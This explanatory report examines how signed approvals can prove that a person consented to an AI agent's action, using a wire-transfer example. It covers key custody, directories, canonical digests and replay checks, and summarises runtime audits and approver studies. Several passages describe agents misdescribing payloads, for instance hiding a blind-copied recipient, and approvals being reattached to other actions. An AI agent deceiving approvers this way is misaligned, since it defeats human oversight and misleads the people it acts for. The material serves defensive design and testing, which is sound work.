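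Class C proves little about who approved. Suppose the operator holds Chen's key. When Chen logs in and taps "approve", the operator's system signs the digest. But one of the operator's employees could also run the signing program by hand while Chen is on holiday, and the bank would receive an equally valid signature from the same key. The operator can offer its login records as support, but it wrote those as well.

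A Class C signature is therefore only the operator's word, which may still be some evidence if the operator is reputable and has no stake in the dispute, but is much weaker evidence if the operator is a suspect. In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, a draft from a different company, Nelson (2026) also tries to reduce reliance on the operator by allowing only the user's private key to sign a delegation to an agent.

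### Who vouches that the key is Chen's

Somebody has to vouch that the key behind a signature is Jordan Chen's. Schrock's draft uses an approver directory for this, a signed list that links each approver's identifier to a public key. Each entry also gives the key's custody class and validity period, and the approver's roles. A receipt includes proof that the entry was on the list, so the bank can check this without contacting the company. The draft does not cover how the directory's keeper established that "jchen-controller" is the human Jordan Chen.

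If the operator of the approval system controls the directory, it can fake Chen's approval without the private key in Chen's phone. It can create a new pair of keys, list the new public key under "jchen-controller" and sign the fraudulent transfer with the matching private key. The signature is valid and the directory lists the key as Chen's, so the receipt attributes to Chen an approval that Chen never gave. Schrock calls this "relocating the forgery rather than preventing it".

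The draft therefore requires the approvers' own organization to sign the directory. If the operator maintains it, an administrator at the organization or a group of existing approvers must countersign every new entry. Relying parties should treat a directory signed only by the operator as no better than Class C, even if each approval came from a security key. Schrock acknowledges that the company's reference software doesn't yet apply this rule, so a bank using it would have to find out for itself who signed the directory.

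Putting the company in charge protects it against a dishonest operator. It protects the bank less in a dispute with the company, because the company is then vouching for the key while being a party to the dispute. The draft also lets a relying party use approver keys that it has fixed in advance. A bank could check Chen's passport and register Chen's public key at a branch, and would then not need the company's directory.

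How much an enrolment proves depends on how closely someone checked who was enrolling. *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance* (Sakimura, 2025) summarizes NIST's rules for linking keys to accounts. At the highest identity level, a person must receive or register the first key on site, in front of an agent who checks identities. If this happens in a separate session from the identity check, the provider must compare a biometric sample, such as a fingerprint, with the one it took earlier. The level below also permits remote enrolment or sending a key to a confirmed address.

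A key added later can undermine the original identity check. Sakimura points out that NIST's rules let anyone who logs in to a password-only account add a much stronger key. A thief with Chen's password could register their own security key and from then on sign as Chen. The provider must notify the account holder through a separate channel, but Sakimura considers this only a partial remedy. One proposed fix is to require a login at least as strong as the new key. The provider could instead rate the key no higher than the login used to add it, or repeat the identity check.

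In a dispute, a key's history can therefore matter as much as the signature. NIST requires providers to record when a user added each key and recommends recording the source of the request, such as its network address. If someone added a key to Chen's account from an unfamiliar address the night before the transfer, the bank has good reason to doubt the approval. A key that Chen has used for two years without complaint is much stronger evidence.

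### Two approvals from two people

Companies don't let the person who proposes a payment approve it, so that fraud requires at least two people. Schrock's draft applies this rule to agents. Under the draft, an initiator may not approve its own action, and if a policy requires several approvals, each must come from a different approver.

For the $2,400,000 transfer, Chen and a colleague each sign a separate approval file. Both files contain the same payload digest, but each has its own approver identifier and random number. They also share a second random value that identifies this authorization attempt, so nobody can combine Chen's signature from an abandoned attempt with the colleague's signature from a later one.

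The relying party then checks that the two approvers' identifiers differ from each other and from the initiator's. It must also get the list of eligible approvers from the policy or from the server that authorizes the payment. If it accepted a list from the presenter of the signatures, the presenter could choose two cooperative signers.

Comparing the initiator's and approver's identifiers is a weaker check when the initiator is an agent. "Agent-recon-7" will never match "jchen-controller", but if Chen told the agent to prepare the transfer, Chen has in effect both proposed and approved it. To prevent this, the policy has to bar the person who instructed the agent from approving the action, and the record has to identify that person. The draft has an optional field for the agent's identity and the delegation it acts under, but treats the contents as an unverified claim.

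One person may also have two identifiers. The company behind the draft has a formal model with a proven property called "NoHumanFillsTwoSlots". But software can compare only identifiers and keys, and the company's formal models don't yet cover the directory. The property therefore holds for actual people only if the directory gives each person a single identity. Schrock lists one person with several enrolled identities among the cases the rule doesn't prevent.

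One phone can hold passkeys for two accounts on the same website and unlock both with the same fingerprint, so separate passkeys don't prove that two people approved. NIST advises public services to let several people register a shared device, such as a family phone. A company that needs better evidence can enrol each approver in person and issue each a separate security key. W3C's standard lets attestations for business use include a value unique to the device, which could show that the two signatures came from different keys on different devices. However, one person with both devices and both PINs could still sign twice.

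### Coercion, borrowed devices and authority

An approver who signs under threat produces the same signature as one who signs freely. Requiring a second approver makes coercion harder, but it fails if the two collude or someone threatens both. Schrock claims only that receipts make such events traceable to named approvers, which may deter some insiders.

A thief who steals Chen's phone still needs Chen's fingerprint or PIN to approve a transfer, but an assistant who already knows the PIN could borrow the phone and approve one. The approval would have the right key, the user-verification flag and a clean enrolment history, and Chen could truthfully deny having seen the transfer. Evidence from outside the receipt, such as where Chen was at 17:24, might help to settle who approved it. Contracts and courts would then determine who bears the loss.

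Even if Chen signed freely, Chen may have had no authority to approve the payment. The directory lists roles and the dates they are valid, but it can be out of date, for example if Chen changed jobs last week and nobody ended the entry. A relying party that checks a receipt offline also won't learn whether the company has since revoked the key.

Delegated authority requires a further check. Suppose the finance director, who may approve payments of up to 5 million dollars, lets Chen approve up to 3 million, and the company then cuts the director's limit to 2 million. Under the draft, Chen's limit also falls to 2 million, because a delegate can approve only what both the delegation and the director's own powers allow at the time of signing. Chen's signature on the 2,400,000-dollar transfer would be genuine, but the approval would exceed Chen's authority. To discover this, the bank would need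 both the delegation and the director's limit on 9 June. The draft requires the delegation to accompany the receipt, but the reference software doesn't yet check it.

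## Tying the approval to one exact action

A genuine signature from Chen's phone may still be for a different payment. Before using the signature as evidence for the $2,400,000 transfer, the relying party must confirm that it covers this amount and this account, that the approval was still valid when the money left, and that nobody had already used the approval.

An approval can include strong proof of the approver's identity and still not be tied to one exact action. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) compared several approval designs in scripted trials. In one design, the approver used a passkey on a separate phone, but the signature covered only the agent's run or session. In every test of this design, the approval could be attached to a different action. The researchers' own gateway, in which the signature covers the complete action, stopped all these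 attempts.

### Writing the transfer in one agreed form

Schrock's draft describes the transfer in JSON, a common text format that pairs the name of each property with its value. For the canonical form, the draft follows the rules that Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman define in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*. JCS removes the spaces between items, sorts properties by name at every level, and allows only one way of writing each number and special character. The transfer then looks like this, with line breaks added for reading and two long values shortened:

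```
{"action_type":"wire.release",
"ep_version":"1.0",
"initiator":"ep:entity:agent-recon-7",
"parameters":{"amount":"2400000.00",
  "beneficiary_account_hash":"sha256:...",
  "currency":"USD"},
"policy_id":"...@v12",
"requested_at":"2026-06-09T17:21:04Z",
"target":{"resource":"wire/8841","system":"treasury.example"}}
```

The system calculates this text's SHA-256 digest, which begins with 9f2c in Schrock's example. The payload contains a digest of the receiving account number mixed with random data instead of the number itself, so the company can show the receipt to an auditor without revealing the number. The draft allows this only if the paying system can recalculate the digest from the real account number.

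Numbers are harder to agree on than sorting and spacing. JCS treats every JSON number as a double-precision floating-point value, a format that keeps about 16 significant digits. It turns 4.50 into 4.5, which is harmless, but it also writes 1424953923781206.25 as 1424953923781206.2. Rundgren and colleagues therefore require text strings for numbers that don't suit the format, and they expect developers not to use it for money. In Schrock's payload, the quotation marks around 2400000.00 make the amount a string.

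Even with strings, everyone has to agree on the number of decimal places, because "2400000.00" and "2400000.0" are the same amount but produce different digests. Some software also changes strings as it reads them. Rundgren and colleagues give the example of a program that converts a time into its own date format and back, adding ".000" for the milliseconds, so the digest no longer matches even though the time is the same.

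Kodathala and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose approval design they rated the strongest of the outside designs they tested. The toolkit writes decimal numbers as Python does, which differed from JCS for three of five sample numbers. For example, Python writes 2400000.0 where JCS writes 2400000. A checking program in another language would therefore calculate a different digest.

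This error is on the safe side, because the checking program rejects a good approval instead of accepting a bad one, but it could still do damage in a dispute. If the bank's program calculates a different digest from the company's, the bank can't tell from the mismatch alone whether somebody altered the payment or the two programs wrote a number differently. The Human Authorization and Review Protocol (HARP), one project's proposed standard for approving the work of coding agents, is meant to catch such differences early by requiring every implementation to reproduce a set of official examples byte for byte.

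A digest also protects only the fields that go into it. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), another Internet-Draft, defines an optional "action_ref" digest from four fields: the agent's identifier, the type of action, the scope it requires and the time. Two transfers of different amounts by the same agent at the same moment would share this digest. It is meant to help two monitoring systems detect that they evaluated the same action, but by itself it couldn't show which amount Chen approved. Similarly, if a payload contains "send report.pdf", its digest covers the file's name but not its contents, unless the payload also includes a digest of the file.

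### What Chen signs

If Chen signed only the payload digest, the signature would identify the transfer but leave open when, where and under which rules the approval counts. The approval file adds these details:

| Field | Value in Schrock's example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Payload digest | 9f2c... | Use for a different transfer |
| Policy | Version 12, digest 77ab... | Use under different rules |
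| Audience | payments.example.com | Use at a different system |
| Approver | jchen-controller, first of two | Counting one approval as both |
| Nonce | A random value of at least 128 bits | Passing off an old approval as a new one |
| Attempt value | Another random value, shared by both approvers | Combining signatures from different attempts |
| Validity | 17:21:05 to 17:36:05 | Use after 15 minutes |

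The approval has to include a digest of the policy, not just its name and version number, because someone could edit version 12 without renaming it. If the company changes the policy at 17:23 to require three approvals for such wires, the digest changes too, and an approval under the old rules no longer counts.

The audience field identifies the system that should act on the approval. Without it, two payment systems at the same company might both accept the same signature. The field is easy to forget. Revision 10 of Schrock's draft mentioned an audience in its abstract but left it out of the example file, and revision 11 corrected this.

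At 17:24:40, Chen's phone signs the digest of the finished file, which begins with c41e in the example.

### Checking the transfer before it runs

Before it releases the money, the payment system has to make these checks, among others:

1. It calculates the payload digest from the transfer it is about to make and compares it with the one in each approval file.
2. It calculates each file's digest and verifies the signature with the approver's public key.
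3. It compares the audience in the file with the address in its own settings.
4. It checks that the current time falls between 17:21:05 and 17:36:05.
5. It compares the digest of the policy now in force with the one that Chen signed.
6. It checks that the attempt value is the one registered for this transfer and that nobody has used it yet.

Suppose somebody changes the receiving account after Chen has signed. The payload digest no longer begins with 9f2c, so the first check fails. If they copy the new digest into the approval file, the first check passes but the second fails. Extending the deadline by an hour also makes the second check fail, because the deadline is part of the file that Chen signed.

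The draft allows three results: satisfied, refuse and indeterminate. "Indeterminate" applies when the system can't complete a check, for instance because the policy server doesn't respond, and the system must not treat it as a pass. An auditor will want the log to record "refuse" and "indeterminate" separately, since only a refusal suggests that somebody tampered with the transfer.

These rules are still new. Schrock reports that the version of the check in revision 11 had one program and 27 test cases, all from the company's own code repository. Nobody had yet shown that an independently written program produces the same results.

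### Running the stored payload

The first check is useful only if the system pays exactly what it checked. Many agents pause for approval and then send the request again, so the system has to make sure the request sent after approval is the same as the one sent before.

A safer method is for the system to store the payload when the agent proposes the action. After approval, the agent sends back only an identifier, and the system runs the stored payload. Kodathala and colleagues built their gateway this way. If the agent sends the parameters again anyway, the gateway compares their digest with the stored one and runs nothing if the two digests differ.

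Storing the payload also produces better evidence. If the wrong supplier receives the money, the company can retrieve the payload whose digest Chen signed and compare it with the bank's record, field by field. If the company had kept only the digest, it could check whether a suspected payload matched but couldn't recover the original.

### Using an approval once

A nonce makes each approval unique, but it can't stop anyone from presenting the same approval twice. To prevent that, the payment system has to record which approvals it has accepted. It must also check an approval and mark it as used in one indivisible step, or two copies of a request that arrive together could both pass the check. Schrock's company tested the protocol without this step using a formal model, a mathematical description that software can search for failures, and found a sequence in which the same receipt worked more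 than once.

Expiry keeps the list of used approvals short. HARP requires systems to keep a record of each one at least until it expires, plus an allowance for differences between clocks. After that, the time check would reject the approval anyway. Expiry also limits how much can change between the decision and the payment. For example, Chen might approve the transfer at 17:24 and learn at 17:50 that someone has broken into the supplier's email.

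The single-use rule holds only among systems that share one list of used approvals. A bank that verifies the receipt offline can't tell whether a separate system accepted the same approval earlier, although the audience field should have stopped that system from accepting it.

A single approval also doesn't guarantee a single payment. The system marks the approval as used at 17:25:02. If the connection to the bank fails a second later, the company won't know whether the money left, and sending the instruction again could pay the supplier twice. Schrock's draft forbids blind retries, so somebody has to find out whether the first payment went through before trying again.

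### Dynamic linking in European payment law

European payment law has had a similar rule, called dynamic linking, since 2018. It applies when a customer pays online and the bank requires strong customer authentication, which usually means two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The authentication produces a code that the bank accepts as the customer's approval.

Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), in the chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, requires the bank to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either must invalidate it. The bank must also protect the amount, the payee and the information on the payer's screen from tampering throughout the process.

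Dynamic linking covers less than a digest of the whole payload. Article 5 ties the code only to the amount and the payee, so a change to the payment date or the reference doesn't have to invalidate it. For an ordinary purchase, most of the risk comes from these two fields. An agent's action can do harm through many other parameters, such as the list of people who receive an email or the folder in a delete command, so its approval has to cover all of them.

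The law also leaves the method open. According to the European Banking Authority (EBA), which answers questions about the regulation, the bank doesn't have to calculate the code on the payer's device. The EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* allows a code that includes only part of the payee's account number, or none of it, as long as the bank meets Article 5's requirements another way. A code can therefore be lawful even if the only link between it and the payee is in the bank's own systems. Such a code would protect the payer against a changed account number, but an outsider would have to trust the bank's records to know what the payer approved.

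The EU is revising its payment law. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted the new texts by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, but in early November Parliament still had to give them a second reading (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). According to *Ue*, a news agency report on the vote by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, the new regulation's measures will take effect 18 to 21 months after publication, so mid-2028 at the earliest.

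### Approvals that cover more than one action

Few people want to sign every payment separately, and European law allows one code for a batch. That code must be specific to the batch's total amount and payees. The Central Bank of Malta asked whether it must be specific to every account number in a file that might contain thousands. The EBA's *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* answers that it must, and that changing, adding or deleting a single account number must invalidate the code.

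The EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, however, says that the payer only has to be able to check the list of payees "should the payer wish to do so". If Chen approves a batch of 800 payments, the code is good evidence that a particular supplier was on the list but weak evidence that Chen noticed that supplier. Article 5 also mentions only the total, so the code doesn't have to be tied to the amount each supplier receives. A digest of the complete file would tie the approval to those amounts too.

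Plans resemble batches but are often much vaguer. If a plan lists 40 invoices with their amounts and accounts, the company can treat it as a batch and compare each payment with the list. If the plan says "settle the June invoices", Chen's signature covers only that sentence. It is evidence that Chen wanted the agent to pay suppliers in June, which may help show that the agent had a legitimate task. It is not evidence that Chen approved a $2,400,000 transfer to an account that the agent found later.

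Schrock's draft requires a new approval when a plan expands beyond what the approver signed, and implementers must test for this case. HARP treats a plan, a set of code changes and a command as separate types of item, each with its own digest. A system that follows HARP can't mistake approval of a plan for approval of a command, because the digests don't match. But the developer then has to approve both the plan and the later commands, which brings back the repeated prompts that approving a plan was supposed to avoid.

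Session approvals let an agent work until the user closes the program or a time limit passes. Such an approval shows a relying party that somebody allowed the agent to work during that period, but not that anyone approved a particular action. HARP's session approvals are narrower because the signed decision must identify the session and covers only one exact item. The agent may be able to run the same test command all afternoon without asking again, but it can't use that approval to run a different one.

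Standing grants cover actions furthest in the future. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), an article by the law firm Ashfords, describes a change from "a one-off instruction into an ongoing mandate". One of its examples is an agent that pays every supplier invoice matching an approved purchase order. The customer has approved a rule, and the software decides which payments satisfy it.

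The evidence is better if the grant is an exact, signed document. Kodathala and colleagues propose a standard under which a later action must match every parameter of the action the user approved, except those the grant explicitly leaves open within a limit. The grant must also have an expiry date and a maximum number of uses.

Suppose Chen signs a grant that lets the agent pay one supplier's account up to 300,000 dollars at a time, no more than four times before 30 June. When the agent pays 240,000 dollars, a relying party can verify Chen's signature on the grant and compare the account and the amount with its terms. It also has to know how many payments the agent had already made under the grant and whether Chen had revoked it. Neither fact is in the signed document, so the system that pays has to keep count of the payments. Kodathala and colleagues found that a total budget in Google's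 Agent Payments Protocol works only if the company using the protocol stores and adds up the earlier payments itself.

Chen's grant also allows 1.2 million dollars in total, four times the largest single payment. A company that requires two approvals for large wires should apply that rule to the grant's total. Otherwise, one person could use a grant to approve an amount that would normally need two approvals.

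If everything matches, the record shows that Chen accepted the rule and that the software applied it correctly, but not that Chen would have approved this payment if asked. But a company can test a rule much more easily than a person's attention. It can run last year's payments through the rule and count how many known frauds would have passed. For routine payments, the result of that test may be better evidence than hundreds of approvals from someone who has stopped reading them.

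### How ten agent runtimes handle approval

Most developers don't build any of this themselves. They use an agent runtime, ready-made software that runs the agent's loop and provides a way to pause for approval. In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues published an audit of ten runtimes. They ran test programs against nine and only read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. They used a simple stand-in for the language model so that a real model's behavior wouldn't affect the results.

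The results have twelve rows because two runtimes, CrewAI and AutoGen, offer two kinds of approval each. In eight rows, the researchers could measure whether the action that ran after approval had to be the one that the person had approved:

| Result | Rows | Runtimes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 3 | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval of code, MCP Python SDK |
| Partial | 1 | Google ADK |
| Fail | 4 | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI's approval of tool calls |

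The three systems that passed use different methods. OpenAI's runtime ties each request to one payload in canonical form and stops if the parameters differ. AutoGen runs exactly the code the person approved, while the MCP software keeps the parameters on the server. Google's runtime rejected all five mismatched approvals that arrived through its normal interface, but it did not protect against someone who could edit its stored data. In the four that failed, an approval could become attached to a different action, though the researchers rated the gap in CrewAI as minor.

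Enforcement of single use was also weak. In five rows, the runtime recorded an approval's use only in the saved state of the agent's run. If someone restored an earlier copy of that state, the approval became valid again because it had no nonce or expiry of its own. Two rows passed because the runtime requires a new approval for every call.

None of the runtimes produced an approval record that a third party could verify. Most stored the approval as an unsigned yes-or-no value, like the log line "approved by jchen". The researchers learned this by reading the runtimes' interfaces and code, not by testing them, so they left it out of their counts. They also found no limit on the number of pending approvals in any of the seven rows where they could measure it, so an agent that keeps asking can tire people into clicking yes.

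Eight rows are too few to estimate how common the problem is, and the audit left out Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, which are proprietary. The researchers also built a competing gateway, which gives them an interest in the result. But they published their code and data, so the makers of the runtimes can check the findings.

The audit covers what each runtime does by default, and a careful team can add much of what is missing. A company that relies on an approval therefore can't judge it by the name of the runtime. The version number may not help either, since an earlier report listed Agno versions up to 3.0.9 as affected by the mismatch between approved and executed actions, but Kodathala and colleagues found the same failure in 3.0.10 and in 3.1.3, the newest release they tested. The company has to test its own installation by approving a harmless action, changing one of its parameters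 and checking that the system refuses to run the changed action.

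## Proving what the approver was shown

The checks described so far let the company prove that a key enrolled to Jordan Chen signed a transfer of 2,400,000 dollars to a particular account. Chen may accept this and still object that the phone showed 240,000 dollars and the name of the old supplier. The signature can't settle the matter, because Chen's device signed a digest, which doesn't prove what the screen displayed.

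### Signing bytes and reading a screen

*WYSIWYS?* (Landrock and Pedersen, 1998) gave this problem its name, which is short for "what you see is what you sign". *What is WYSIWYS?*, from their company, Cryptomathic, describes the goal as being able to show that the text on the signer's screen is authentic and that the user can sign only if nobody has tampered with the document.

The goal can't be met literally. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues point out in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that nobody sees the bits they sign, only one of the many possible pictures software can make from them. They therefore propose a looser requirement that what the signer saw and what any later verifier sees must have the same meaning, regardless of when the verifier looks or on which computer. The two pictures don't have to match exactly, just as a faxed order is still valid if the copy is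 blurry. For Chen's transfer, an auditor who opens the receipt in 2028 with different software has to read the same amount and payee that Chen read in June 2026.

Passkeys don't prove what the approver was shown. Kodathala and colleagues note that the device signs the challenge without displaying it, so the user sees whatever the web page shows. Estonia's ID cards have a similar gap. Estonians have used them to make hundreds of millions of electronic signatures, and in online signing the service provider sends the signer only a digest of the document, according to the thesis *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture*. This practice, known as blind signing, is convenient for everyone, but it doesn't protect the signer against a provider that sends the digest of a different document.

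A faulty display can harm either side in a dispute. Josang and Alfayyadh warn in *Robust WYSIWYS* that a compromised computer can wrongly impose liability on a signer or wrongly remove it. Chen needs evidence of what the screen showed if Chen is telling the truth about it, and the company needs the same evidence if Chen saw the correct amount and is lying.

### Three valid signatures at Bybit

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than 1.4 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, the largest such theft on record. The money was in a wallet that released funds only after at least three people had signed (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*), and three people did sign. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, the wallet's web interface displayed a legitimate transaction while the signers' hardware wallets, the small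 devices that hold their keys, received different data. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that all the signers had seen the correct address on the screen (Blockworks, *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*).

The record of this approval would pass every check in the previous two sections, because the right people signed with their own keys and the signatures covered the exact transaction that ran. A relying party that made only those checks would conclude that three authorized people had agreed to hand over the wallet.

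Requiring three signers didn't help because they all relied on the same interface. Suppose each approver misses one bad transaction in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same one only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. But if the same false display shows all three a harmless transaction, none of them has a reason to refuse, and the later approvals add almost no evidence to the first. A company that wants a second approval to count as separate evidence should have the second approver check the payment on a system that doesn't share software with the first approver's.

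A hardware wallet can provide such a check because it has its own screen, but the screen is useful only if the person can understand what it shows. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the blockchain's development, cites Bybit as a case in which the attackers presented users with data they couldn't interpret, according to Coin Insider's *Ethereum Foundation Launches “Clear Signing” Standard to Replace Unreadable Transaction Approvals*.

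No AI agent was involved at Bybit, but when an agent writes its own approval prompts, approvers see the payload through the agent's description, as Bybit's approvers saw it through the web interface.

### Drawing the prompt from the payload

The first step is to stop the agent from writing the approval prompt. Schrock's draft requires the signing software to generate the readable text from the exact payload that the digest covers, and forbids it to use a separately supplied description. If the amount in the payload is 2,400,000, the prompt shows 2,400,000, however the agent describes the payment.

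But the agent still chooses the values in the payload and can choose them to mislead. Kodathala and colleagues describe payloads that push the harmful part out of view, use field names that look like the system's own labels, or carry a second recipient in a field the approver is unlikely to check. Two different actions can also produce the same prompt. The researchers demonstrated this with the approval form in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A payment of 10 and a payment of 10,000 to a different account produced identical requests, because the form passes on whatever text the server supplies. Under the standard, developers are already supposed to send sensitive requests through a separate web page instead.

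Google's Agent Payments Protocol had a milder version of the problem. It ties the payment to the payee's identifier, but its sample approval card shows a name the merchant chose, so two payees can look the same.

In the researchers' own gateway, the card puts every value in quotation marks and states its type. It marks invisible characters and shortens long values, with a button to expand them. The title lists every recipient and account, and field names that the agent chose appear only in a separate section. The agent's explanation, if the card includes it, sits in a closed box marked as untrusted. The researchers also test that different payloads always produce different cards. If two payments could produce the same card, a saved copy wouldn't show which one the approver saw.

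An approver who sees only the most important fields can miss more attacks. In a simulation, an approver who saw just the payee and the amount, the two fields that European dynamic linking covers, let 20% of attacks through, compared with 6% for one who saw the full card.

### How 15 language models answered

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues measured how much the source of the text shown to an approver matters. Their approvers were 15 language models from nine vendors, since some agents already send approval requests to a model instead of a person. Each model saw the user's task and a request, then approved or refused it. The researchers wrote 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. They presented each request in three ways: as the agent's own description, as a card drawn from the payload with the agent's explanation in an untrusted box, and as the same card without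 the box. Each model judged every version four times, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

In one attack, the user asks the agent to email a report to their boss. The agent does so but also blind-copies another address, and leaves the copy out of its description. All 15 models approved the email when shown the description and refused it when shown the card.

| | Agent's description | Card drawn from the payload |
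|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused (catch rate) | 30% | 98% |
| Lowest and highest model | 13% and 52% | 90% and 100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 1.4 | About 40 |

The last row applies the calculation used earlier for human approvers. An approval based on the agent's description would lower a 1% risk to 0.70%, while one based on the card would lower it to about 0.02%. The second figure is sensitive to rounding because very few attacks slipped through.

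When the models read the descriptions without the card, they caught no attacks of several kinds, including extra recipients and outright false descriptions, because the text contained no sign of them. Some attack descriptions were even identical to the description of a harmless request, so no approver could have told them apart. When the agent's description did repeat the warning sign, a web address made to look like a familiar one, the models caught 96% of the attacks without the card. With the card, their lowest catch rate was 88%, for attacks that openly replaced one value with another plausible one.

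Most of the refusals of harmless requests came from a flaw in the test material. The message bodies contained placeholder text instead of real content, and this text appeared on the card but not in the agent's description. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the model gave the placeholder as the reason. A model could reasonably object to sending a boss the words "report placeholder". Without those 88, the models would have refused about 2% of the harmless requests. The flaw can't explain the high catch rate. Only 81 of the 1,348 refusals of attacks mentioned a placeholder, and counting all 81 as missed attacks would still leave a catch rate of 92%.

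The study had no human participants, so it didn't measure how often people would catch these attacks. People often give little attention even to accurate prompts, and a more detailed card takes longer to read. But the experiment shows that the agent's description often lacks the information an approver needs. A record that preserves only such a description is weak evidence that the approver consented to the payload, however carefully they read it.

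It is also unclear how the agent's explanation would affect people's decisions if it stayed on the card. The researchers simulated two kinds of approver on 609 attacks adapted from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, with the agent lying about each action. An approver that compared the card with the task let 3% of attacks through, compared with 54% when it saw only the agent's description. An approver that believed the agent let 54% through whether it saw the card or only the description, but 5% once the researchers removed the explanation from the card. The language models behaved like the first kind, and the explanation changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. Until someone tests people, leaving the explanation out is the safer choice.

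### Proof of signing and proof of consent

Kodathala and colleagues also checked a formal model of their gateway with Tamarin, a program that can prove a property as well as find attacks. The results separate two statements that a relying party might want to make about Chen:

- Proof of signing: if a judge who has only Chen's public key accepts the receipt, Chen's device signed exactly this digest for exactly this approval request.
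- Proof of consent: if the judge accepts the receipt, Chen approved the action that the digest stands for.

Proving that Chen signed requires assuming that Chen, rather than the agent, enrolled the key. Proving that Chen consented also requires assuming that the web page requesting the signature showed the card for the challenge it sent to the device, and that Chen decided from the card's trusted fields rather than the agent's explanation.

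The researchers then removed the assumptions one at a time. When they no longer assumed an honest page, Tamarin found an attack in which the page shows one card and obtains a signature for another. The proof of consent fails, but the proof of signing still holds. When the approver may rely on the agent's explanation, the agent can describe a payment of 5 to Alice while the payload sends 500 to an attacker. The device again signs the real payload, but the person has agreed only to the payment the agent described.

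A better signature wouldn't help show what Chen saw. Suppose two pages send Chen's phone the same challenge, but one shows $2,400,000 and the other shows $240,000. In both cases Chen touches the sensor, and the phone returns a valid signature over the same digest. A judge with only the receipt and the public key can't know which page Chen saw.

In this design, the agent can't reach the approval page, so a false card would have to come from the gateway's server. The relying party therefore still has to trust the operator about what the signer saw, even though a passkey on Chen's phone removes the need to trust the operator about who signed.

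### Signing a digest of the display

One way to reduce that trust is to include the display in what the approver signs. Schrock's approval file has an optional field for a digest of the display, which begins with 4a8e in the example. Chen's signature covers this field and the rest of the file, so nobody can later substitute a different text.

The relying party still needs a way to tell whether the digest belongs to an honest display. In the most thorough version that Schrock describes, both sides use fixed rules for turning a payload into text. The relying party applies the rules to the payload, computes the digest of the resulting text and compares it with the one Chen signed. It also checks a separate signature from the approval software, using a key it obtained independently of whoever presented the receipt. If the software had displayed 240,000 dollars and reported this truthfully, the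 digests would differ and the payment system would refuse the transfer with the reason "display-mismatch". The reason would be "display-unbound" if the evidence were missing and "display-untrusted" if it came from an unknown source.

A match doesn't prove that the text reached the screen, because dishonest software could report the correct digest and display something else. Schrock acknowledges this and adds that a match doesn't prove legal consent either. The relying party now has to trust a particular piece of software instead of a web page, which is an improvement if an independent party can inspect the software and the operator can't secretly change it.

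*Self-Contained Digitally Signed Documents* (Soderstrom, 2014) proposes signing the image the user sees rather than the data behind it. This would suit a human reader such as a judge, who could look at the same image Chen saw. A payment system has more use for structured data, so an approval of a transfer would also have to tie the image to the payload.

Schrock's approval file can also record what the agent told the approver. An optional field holds the agent's reason for asking, in up to 280 characters, and every approver of the same action must sign the same reason. Schrock's example is "Exceeds my single-action limit; new beneficiary." If Chen's phone had displayed those words, Chen could hardly claim to have thought the money was going to a longtime supplier. The signature proves that the words were in the file, but displaying them on the screen still depends on the same software.

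### Screens that the agent cannot draw on

Stronger evidence requires a display that neither the agent nor an intruder on the same computer can control. Kodathala and colleagues found that showing the card on a separate phone protected no better than showing it on the agent's computer in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed for unrelated reasons. But they didn't test tampering with the computer's display, which is what a separate screen is meant to protect against.

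Several products offer such a screen, and they differ in what the relying party still has to trust:

| System | What draws the text | What the relying party still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Android Protected Confirmation | A protected part of the phone | The phone's maker |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | The web browser | The browser and the computer it runs on |
| Hardware wallet with clear signing | The wallet's own screen | The wallet's software and the file that translates the transaction |

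Android Protected Confirmation comes closest to what Landrock and Pedersen wanted. According to Android's *Protected Confirmation*, the prompt appears in an interface that runs apart from the rest of the phone, so the answer is trustworthy even if someone has compromised Android itself. When the user agrees, the phone returns a block of data containing the text it displayed and a random number from the relying party, signed with a key that only this kind of confirmation can use. The relying party must then compare the text with what it expected. Android's *ConfirmationPrompt* calls this check vital because the user has approved only the text.

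Few people will ever use Android Protected Confirmation. In a source code note, Android's developers deprecated the feature, which means that they advise against using it and may remove it. Each phone maker had to write and maintain its own display code for the protected area, which was expensive, and few apps had adopted the feature. The developers acknowledge that the more common alternatives are less secure. The feature's current status is somewhat unclear. *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, from the independent Android version OmniROM, records that developers withdrew a related change because it had accidentally deprecated part of the feature. The developer page, last updated in February 2026, still describes the feature without a warning. A company can use it on phones that support it but shouldn't count on future phones having it.

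Secure Payment Confirmation extends passkeys to online purchases. The browser, not the shop's page, displays the payee and the amount, and it adds the same details to the client data that the passkey signs. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2023) states that one purpose is to produce "cryptographic evidence that the user has confirmed transaction details". These signed details are much better evidence than a bare digest, but malicious software with enough control over the computer could still alter what the browser displays.

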